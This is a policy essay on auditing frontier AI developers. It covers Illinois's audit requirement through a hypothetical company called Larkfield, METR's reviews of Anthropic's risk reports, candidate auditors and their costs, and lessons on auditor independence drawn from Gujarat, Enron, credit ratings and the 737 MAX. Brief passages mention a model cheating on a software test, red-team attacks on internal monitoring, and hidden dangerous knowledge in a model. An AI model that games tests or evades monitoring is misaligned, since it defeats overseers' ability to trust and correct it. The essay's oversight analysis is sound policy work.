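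The auditor then grades each finding. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* uses a scale that would work here. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on a claim, and a critical one probably overturns the conclusion. The auditor rates the 600 unread cases and the 400 missing ones as critical.

Larkfield receives the findings, with the evidence, and has ten working days to comment. It shows that 150 of the 400 missing requests were duplicates, so the auditor changes the figure to 250. Larkfield also asks the auditor to describe the company's statement about outside experts as "imprecise" instead of "misleading", but it offers no new facts, and the auditor refuses. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a company correct factual errors but giving it no say over the conclusions. The auditor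 keeps both requests on file so that anyone who later compares the draft with the final report can see why they differ.

The lead auditor concludes that Larkfield did not substantially comply, because staff left up to 850 weapons-related requests unread and the company misdescribed an outside test. Larkfield did keep its promise to add safeguards before release, and the report gives reasonable assurance of that. The Illinois act does not define "substantially", so another auditor might have reached a different overall conclusion. Readers can judge between the two conclusions only if the report explains the auditor's reasons.

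### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No developer has yet had an Illinois audit, but METR has done much of this work at Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks of its own models. One METR review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

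METR began its review on 6 March 2026. It read confidential material, including an internal review of the report, and drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. It picked out five main claims and rated each on its reasoning, the clarity of its evidence and whether METR agreed with it. Anthropic received a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the final text on 27 April.

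The reviewers found that the weakest point was a survey. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. They had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 49%. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening that the results would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category.

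Five of the 16 participants had first chosen a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model had reached the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted "one missing response to a question as a negative response" (METR, 2026). The small sample was a lesser problem. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and all had said no, up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed.

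METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. An auditor who checked only the conclusion would have passed the report and left the survey unchanged. METR published its review of the original text together with a second version that accounted for the correction it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

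Outside reviews vary widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work behind it as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers had only the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Over the same months, another METR team worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. The team studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, and METR took no payment.

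The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main index of test scores gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The team attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called this a guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could be different.

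Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

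With access to the private version of Anthropic's August report, the team also found a difference in tone. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, so an auditor who checked only its literal truth would have passed it.

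METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor in Illinois may face the same uncertainty. If Larkfield's framework required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of its research, the auditor could not tell from an estimated speedup of between 1.1 and 2.9 times whether the company was late in adding them. The auditor would have to report that the evidence was inconclusive and recommend that Larkfield choose a threshold it can measure.

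## Who carries out the audits and what they cost

Larkfield's audit needs people who can sample a log, break into a network, question a manager and judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Few organisations, if any, employ people with all these skills. Several of the best testers have no legal right to examine a model, and the EU office that has this right gained it only in August 2026.

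### Six candidates

| Body | Legal power | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can fine | Technical staff and a panel of outside experts | Strong on paper | Public money | Must also apply the rest of the AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers | Testing models and attacking safeguards | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Public money, but needs developers' goodwill | More than 100 technical staff |
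| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | None over developers | Testing models, especially for security | By agreement, or from published weights | Public money | Depends on Congress and the administration |
| Accounting and certification firms | Whatever the audit law or contract gives them | Sampling, records and internal controls | Long practice with confidential files | The audited company pays | Many auditors, few who can test a model |
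| Specialist non-profits and start-ups | Whatever the audit law or contract gives them | Testing models and reading their reasoning | Sometimes deep, usually by invitation | Varies; some refuse developers' money | Small teams |
| The developer's internal auditors | None | Close knowledge of the company's systems | Complete, if managers allow it | Low | There all year |

The EU AI Office has the broadest powers to examine a model without the developer's consent. Under the AI Act, the Commission normally starts by asking for documents. If these don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can request access through the model's software interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to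 do the testing, including members of a scientific panel of up to 60 people. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, with $2 billion in revenue, 3% would be $60 million.

This passage of the Act doesn't mention weights, so an official who wanted to fine-tune Larkfield's model would have to argue that fine-tuning counts as an appropriate technical means. The AI Office is still better known for rules than for tests, because it organised the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

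The UK's AI Security Institute has spent three years testing models from the leading developers, but no law requires them to cooperate, so OpenAI or Anthropic could withhold new models.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic jointly with the British institute in 2024. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the weights, so CAISI could test the models on its own computers without asking permission, which it could not do with Larkfield's model.

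Accounting firms have the most experience signing audit conclusions, but in the EU's platform audits they often relied on the platform's own definitions. An accountant would probably have noticed that 400 requests were missing from Larkfield's review log, because financial auditors routinely check that records are complete. But the accountant might not have noticed a model cheating on a software test.

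The specialists have the reverse problem. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and tested its internal monitoring by attacking it, and Redwood Research helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but neither certifies that companies have followed a law. Another new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), promotes audits and designs methods for them. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, is also the lead author of the paper that proposed the four assurance levels. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that plans a few pilot audits and does not want to become a regular auditor.

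Larkfield's internal auditors could examine every version on the day it was ready, which an outside auditor who only visits could not do. An outside auditor can use their work after repeating a sample of it, much as financial auditors do with a company's internal checks. If the internal team had tested the review procedure every month for a year, the outside auditor could repeat three of the twelve tests and use the time saved to examine the weights.

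In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) reports that Brundage expects existing audit and testing firms to enter the market alongside start-ups. Brundage suggests combining staff from organisations such as an audit firm, a company that tests network defences, a safety non-profit and a university. A mixed team would cover the skills that Larkfield's audit needs, but someone has to sign the report, and an accountant may hesitate to take responsibility for a biologist's judgement.

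### Splitting the work between public and private bodies

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out which parts of an AI audit a government should do itself. They recommend direct public involvement where a failure could do great harm, the evidence is highly sensitive, and a company's claims are expensive to verify.

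By this reasoning, public bodies would run the safety-critical tests of advanced AI that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, which already exist in other industries, and tests that only involve sending requests to the model. At Larkfield, government scientists would fine-tune the model to look for hidden knowledge of viruses, an accounting firm would check a sample of the review log, and a security firm would try to copy the weights.

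The division makes good sense for weapons. Governments hold classified information about pathogens that a private tester can't get, and a public body doesn't depend on Larkfield's fee. The argument is weaker for other dangers, because in a field this new an auditor's expertise may matter more than whether the auditor is public or private. METR's staff have examined internal models and confidential evidence about automated research, and no US agency has published comparable work on that subject.

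Stein and colleagues also estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of employees for the task, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Low government pay makes it hard to hire that many. Illinois avoided this problem by giving the whole audit to a private firm, but the state will therefore depend on the testing skills of the auditor Larkfield chooses.

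### Private auditors under a public supervisor

In the US, private firms audit listed companies' finances, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the auditors in the public interest. Brundage proposes a similar board for AI. It would pay more than the government does so that it could hire technical staff, but would still have public authority to fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

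In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a federal version, the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CAISI would license independent verification organisations and receive their audit results. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year. CAISI could refer problems to the Attorney General and would publish summaries of the auditors' findings across the industry.

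The federal audit would cover more than the Illinois one. The auditor would assess whether the developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it, so the auditor could object that 20 exploited software flaws is too high a limit. The auditor would also have a right of access to staff, whereas the Illinois act mentions only materials. But the draft would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed the draft as written before 2028, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. No member had introduced it by early December.

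California's version is voluntary. SB 813, which the governor signed in September, requires the state to certify verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Business groups doubted that the state could supervise these organisations well. Under a July version of the bill, a seven-member commission would have written the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI, and pointed out that established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists.

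This objection is strongest against standards that cover every use of AI. A supervisor that dealt only with catastrophic risks from a few developers would need a much narrower range of expertise. It would still need people who can tell a thorough test from a careless one, and would have to hire them from the same small labour market that auditors come from.

### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose giving private bodies a larger role. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each regulator would write its own detailed rules and methods, and every developer would have to buy one regulator's services. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

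If a government decided that thieves must not be able to copy the weights of any frontier model, one regulator might require two people to approve each copy and inspect the logs every month. Another might require a device that limits how much data can leave the building. Legislators would not have to understand the device. Larkfield would choose between the regulators on price and convenience, so each would have a reason to find a cheaper method that still worked.

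The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes, but rare disasters give it little to measure. Suppose a good regulator's clients each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, and a bad regulator's clients each have a 3% chance. If the bad regulator had four clients, there would be about a 54% chance that none of them had a catastrophe in five years:

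0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

The government would probably see a clean record and renew the licence. It would need more frequent signals, such as how often hired attackers manage to copy the weights, and would have to collect them itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement on which risks matter most and how they might arise. People would therefore dispute even the choice of outcomes.

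California came close to trying this. Under the January 2026 version of SB 813, each organisation that wanted to verify AI would have submitted its own plan for reducing risk and certified models against its own requirements, according to the California Senate's floor analysis. Each could also have adopted regulations. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, argued that these organisations could adapt faster than fixed rules. The trade group TechNet replied that the scheme lacked clear incentives and sufficient guardrails, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed it. By July, legislators had moved the job of writing standards to the public commission.

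A regulatory market also needs enough customers to support several regulators. With eight frontier developers and four regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. That would make it hard for regulators to be strict. A regulatory market suits the thousands of companies that deploy AI much better than the few that train frontier models.

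### Inspectors inside the company

A yearly auditor arrives after most decisions have been made. Larkfield's managers approved the January 2028 release two days before the final test results came in, and the auditor discovered this in the spring, after hospitals had been using that version for months. An inspector based at Larkfield could have asked for the results at the time.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They walk through the plant, attend meetings and read maintenance records. Specialists join them for difficult questions. US bank regulators keep much larger teams at the biggest banks.

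Inspectors who work inside a company can still look in the wrong place. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that about 110 examiners from two regulators worked inside JPMorgan Chase. That year the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades made through its London office. An inspector who sat with Larkfield's safety team might miss a model that the research team was using in another building. Inspectors can also grow too friendly with people they see every day.

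California is considering whether evaluators should work inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. The governor put this question to a group of experts in September, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). In response, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside advisers.

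On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The state would assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, so the companies would not choose their own inspectors. According to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally. The California Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. An evaluator who saw a dangerous test result could therefore alert the office before the model is released.

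AB 1 is still a bill. California normally bars committees from hearing a new bill for its first 30 days, so the earliest hearing would be in January. Its prospects look better than most bills'. The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, and the state's Attorney General is a sponsor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had already promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported. The federal draft could still override the bill.

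Embedded evaluators would suit a product that changes every six weeks better than a yearly visit does. They could look at all eight or nine versions Larkfield produces in a year, while a visiting auditor has to infer what most of them were like from the company's procedures. California could still use a yearly audit by someone else to check both the evaluators' work and the company's, since people who watched a decision being made are poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

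### How many audits, and how many auditors

Illinois will not publish its first list of filers until 2027, so the number of companies that need an audit is an estimate. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) almost certainly exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds. Microsoft and Amazon easily exceed the revenue threshold and may have trained a large enough model. A few Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, may also qualify if their frontier models are available in Illinois. That makes at least five companies and perhaps about ten, and the calculations below assume eight.

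Nobody has yet completed an audit under the Illinois act. METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and a few other specialist groups have examined frontier models or the companies behind them. The four largest accounting networks and several smaller firms have signed complex assurance reports on technology companies. On a generous count, about a dozen organisations could lead an Illinois audit if they hired or borrowed the skills they lack. Some may not want the work, since the act has the developer retain the auditor. METR, for example, took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research.

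Four business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing California's auditor registry. They were right that auditors lack common procedures and professional rules. They also said auditors lack the resources for complex work, but whether they do depends on how much work there is.

Suppose one audit takes eight people twelve weeks, or 480 staff-days, and an experienced outsider spends another 20 days reviewing it. Eight audits a year would then take 4,000 staff-days. A state with 13 million residents can find the roughly 18 full-time people this requires, assuming each works 220 days a year.

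Staffing the audits would be harder if all eight developers wanted them in the same three months, because the auditors would need 64 people at once. If each team included two people able to test a frontier model and two able to attack a secure network, the auditors would need 16 of each, none with a disqualifying tie to the company they audit. Illinois could ease the shortage by spreading the audits across different quarters. Brundage worries that auditors would otherwise rush out large numbers of poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines.

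Auditors also compete for staff with the companies they audit. Kahn notes that few people combine technical and governance skills, and that AI companies often offer them high pay to join. By the time Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published *Trust but Verify* in November, one of its writers had moved to California's emergency services office, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

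Resident teams would need more people. Seven evaluators at each of eight companies would make 56, not counting supervisors or holiday cover. That is far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues consider possible, but their figure is for public bodies responsible for a whole jurisdiction.

### What one audit costs

No one has published a price for an Illinois audit, so the estimate starts with staff costs. AVERI set out to raise $13 million to fund 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Kahn. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including rent and other overheads, or about $2,100 per working day. A commercial firm would add a profit and might have to match AI companies' salaries, so the table uses higher rates for the larger audits.

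| Cost | Short check | Larkfield's twelve-week audit | Team in the building all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' time | 300 days at $2,100: $630,000 | 500 days at $3,000: $1.5 million | 1,500 days at $4,000: $6 million |
| Computing | $50,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Security, travel and insurance | $70,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |
| Time of Larkfield's own staff | 100 days at $4,000: $400,000 | 250 days at $4,000: $1 million | 750 days at $4,000: $3 million |
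| **Total** | **$1.15 million** | **$3.2 million** | **$12 million** |
| Share of Larkfield's $2 billion revenue | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.6% |
| Share of revenue at the $500 million threshold | 0.23% | 0.64% | 2.4% |

The figures in the table are assumptions, except for the $2,100 daily rate and the two revenues. Two of the assumptions can be checked roughly against real work. METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research took about 140 staff-days (two and a half people for eleven weeks), which would have cost about $300,000 at AVERI's daily rate. Larkfield's auditor has 41 claims to check, while METR was answering one main question, so 500 days seems reasonable.

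The computing figure matches the $400,000 in credits that the Hugging Face investigators used. Most of that money would go on having a model read logs. Running the tests is cheaper. Suppose the auditor gives the model ten attempts at each of the 100 software flaws, with safeguards on and then off. That makes 2,000 attempts. If each used 2 million tokens at $10 per million, the total would be $40,000:

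100 × 10 × 2 × 2 × $10 = $40,000

The security budget would pay for an isolated test environment, computers that block copying, and a sealed archive for the working papers, but not for defending the auditor's whole organisation against a foreign intelligence service. An auditor that kept several developers' secrets on its own premises might need to spend much more, which is another reason to leave the secrets with the developers.

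The cost of Larkfield's own staff is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. Engineers have to find records, set up access and answer questions when they might otherwise be improving the model. Tidy records would reduce this cost. The first audit would probably cost the most, since the auditor could reuse the test plan and software the following year.

Salaries are the largest uncertainty. If the auditors' time in the twelve-week audit cost $6,000 a day instead of $3,000, the total would rise to $4.7 million, or 0.24% of Larkfield's revenue. Better auditing software could lower the total. Brundage describes a colleague's tool that rates the quality of benchmarks and that auditors could apply to a company's private tests without revealing the questions.

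These costs are within the normal range for audits. A listed company with about $2 billion in revenue typically pays a few million dollars a year to have its accounts audited, and Apple, with almost $400 billion, pays roughly $20 million. A SOC 2 report, a common check of a software company's security controls, often costs tens of thousands of dollars. It is much cheaper because the criteria are settled and the auditor mostly reads records, without having to test whether the product can help make a weapon.

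The audit also costs little compared with training the model. If Larkfield spent $200 million on a training run, a $3.2 million audit would add 1.6%. Cost is therefore a weak argument against auditing the largest developers. They could lose more money if an auditor's questions delayed a release, but Illinois doesn't require the audit to be finished before a launch.

Public supervision would add to the cost. The January analysis of California's bill described the state's cost of designating verifiers as unknown and potentially significant. If a supervisor employed ten people at AVERI's average cost per person and split the total among eight developers, each would pay about $580,000 a year. Anthropic has suggested public or pooled funding for the evaluators themselves, so that none depends on a single developer.

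### Small companies

Critics of AI regulation often warn that audits will crush small companies and protect large ones. Their arithmetic is sound, because much of an audit costs the same whatever the company earns. The start-up with $40 million in revenue and a very large model would spend 8% of its revenue on a $3.2 million audit, and almost 3% even on the short check.

Illinois exempts that start-up because it requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company just over the threshold would pay about 0.64% of its revenue for the twelve-week audit, a noticeable expense but unlikely to ruin it. It would also have little reason to limit its revenue to avoid the audit. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the threshold, so a small laboratory owned by a large company must have an audit, but its owner can pay. The objection therefore does not hold for the Illinois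 audit as enacted.

Smaller companies could also face audits. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large business customers might demand them even where no law does. For example, a hospital group could ask the medical software firm for an audit of the note summariser, even if the firm's revenue were below the Illinois threshold. But private customers can accept a cheaper check, and a firm that refuses loses a contract without breaking the law.

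AB 1 would use a different test from Illinois's, applying its strongest duties to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever they earn. According to Mowshowitz, it would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, matching the EU's. The start-up, which has raised $3 billion and trained a model larger than Larkfield's, would probably have to accept embedded evaluators.

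A seven-person team, at the table's $12 million, would be a heavy burden for a company that spent just over $100 million on research. Two evaluators working a combined 440 days a year at $4,000 a day would cost about $1.8 million, or less than 2% of that research budget. California could base the size of each team on how many models a company trains and how it uses them, since a start-up with one model has less to inspect than Google.

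Mowshowitz expects opponents to call the bill a gift to the leading laboratories, and replies that it would restrain companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He is right that a company below the threshold would gain an advantage over them. Companies just above the threshold have the best grounds for complaint, because they would compete with Google under the same rules with a small fraction of its money.

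## Keeping auditors independent and competent

The firm that audits Larkfield in 2028 will want the job again in 2029. Under the Illinois act, Larkfield chooses and pays its auditor and can pick a different one the following year. If the work earns the firm a profit of $300,000 a year, and a harsh report would lose it the client for five years, that report would cost it $1.5 million. If a soft report had a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm $10 million in damages and lost business, the expected cost of a soft report would be only $200,000. Many auditors would still report honestly, even though they would earn less by doing so.

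Other industries have the same problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. When NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, asked for views on AI audits, one respondent warned that "market incentives likely tilt towards incentivizing lax audits" (*Required Evaluations*).

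### The pollution audits of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's air and water, and reports the results to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

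Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
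- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect the check.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
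| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at those under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

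About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and the difference roughly halves when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory that slightly exceeded a limit, but threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

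The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the trial which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years may also be too short for factories to learn how to bribe the engineers. A chimney reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about Larkfield's internal controls.

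Even so, the Gujarat study is the best evidence on how to make auditors honest. It gives reason to doubt that certification and rotation are enough, because Gujarat already had both and its auditors still reported false readings.

### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. A partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk. AI regulators should therefore consider everything a developer buys from its auditor when they judge the auditor's independence. If Larkfield paid a firm $2.2 million for an audit and $5 million for security advice, that firm would have more than three times as much to lose as one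 that did only the audit.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board. The partner in charge of an audit must now change every five years, but a company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation of audit firms.

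The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year. The PCAOB records a serious deficiency when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the four largest firms. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the 2025 figure from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

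| Inspection year | Serious deficiencies at the four largest firms |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other auditors did worse. Flook reports 2025 rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms that the board inspects. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected. These rates may exaggerate the problem, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. PCAOB (2026) also cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. But these firms are experienced, follow detailed standards and know they may be inspected. AI auditors in Illinois will have less experience and vaguer standards, and no agency has a duty to inspect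 their work.

The sharp fall in deficiency rates in 2025 is hard to interpret. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits one year and three of 64 the next, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That change is too large to be due to chance if inspectors chose the audits in the same way both times. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the four firms' combined rate down to 17%, and criticizes the board for not explaining the rest of the drop. According to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026), a staff report in October found that audits had improved at a broad range of firms.

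The board had also lost its leaders and part of its budget while the Trump administration pressed for deregulation, according to Ellis (2026) in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five afterwards. An outsider cannot tell from the rates alone whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient. A similar board for AI would need funding that does not depend on a yearly political decision. It should also publish enough about how it selects and grades audits for others to compare one year with the next.

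### Credit ratings, breast implants and the 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate how safe they were. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

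A ban on result-based fees doesn't stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, because the shopping happens before anyone signs a contract. Larkfield could ask three auditors how they would interpret "substantially complied" and hire the most lenient one for a fixed fee. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank disliked its rating. Illinois could ask each developer to disclose which auditors it approached and why it replaced its previous auditor.

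The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each one. By the time French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, which may well be true. An honest auditor can miss a fraud if the company knows when the auditor is coming and what they will look at.

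EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. An AI auditor could run a similar check more cheaply by choosing a date without warning and asking for that day's logs within the hour. The Illinois act neither provides for surprise requests nor forbids them, so the auditor should write the right to make them into the engagement letter.

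The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying a new design. Boeing employees did this work for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know about the change. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

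Delegation let the agency use fewer staff, but it left officials knowing too little about a critical system. Illinois will delegate too. A private auditor will examine Larkfield, and the state will read a redacted report. The state needs at least a few people who could do parts of the audit themselves. Larkfield should also tell them directly about important changes to a model, since the auditor may not return for months.

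### The rules for AI auditors

The Illinois act bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. The act does not define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an accounting firm that also sells Larkfield tax advice, or one that pays for 100,000 employees to use Larkfield's model. Because the rule applies to the audit firm, it may not cover an individual auditor who owns Larkfield shares, although the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who took part.

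The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, this wording would let a firm meet the experience requirement with experts it hired for an earlier job. The audit clause does not name anyone to judge competence before the work starts, so in practice Larkfield decides.

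California has written more detailed rules about auditors, although it does not require developers to hire one. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before doing a "covered" audit, which checks the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The Illinois audit is probably not covered, but an auditor who also checked Larkfield's compliance with California's law during the same visit would need to register.

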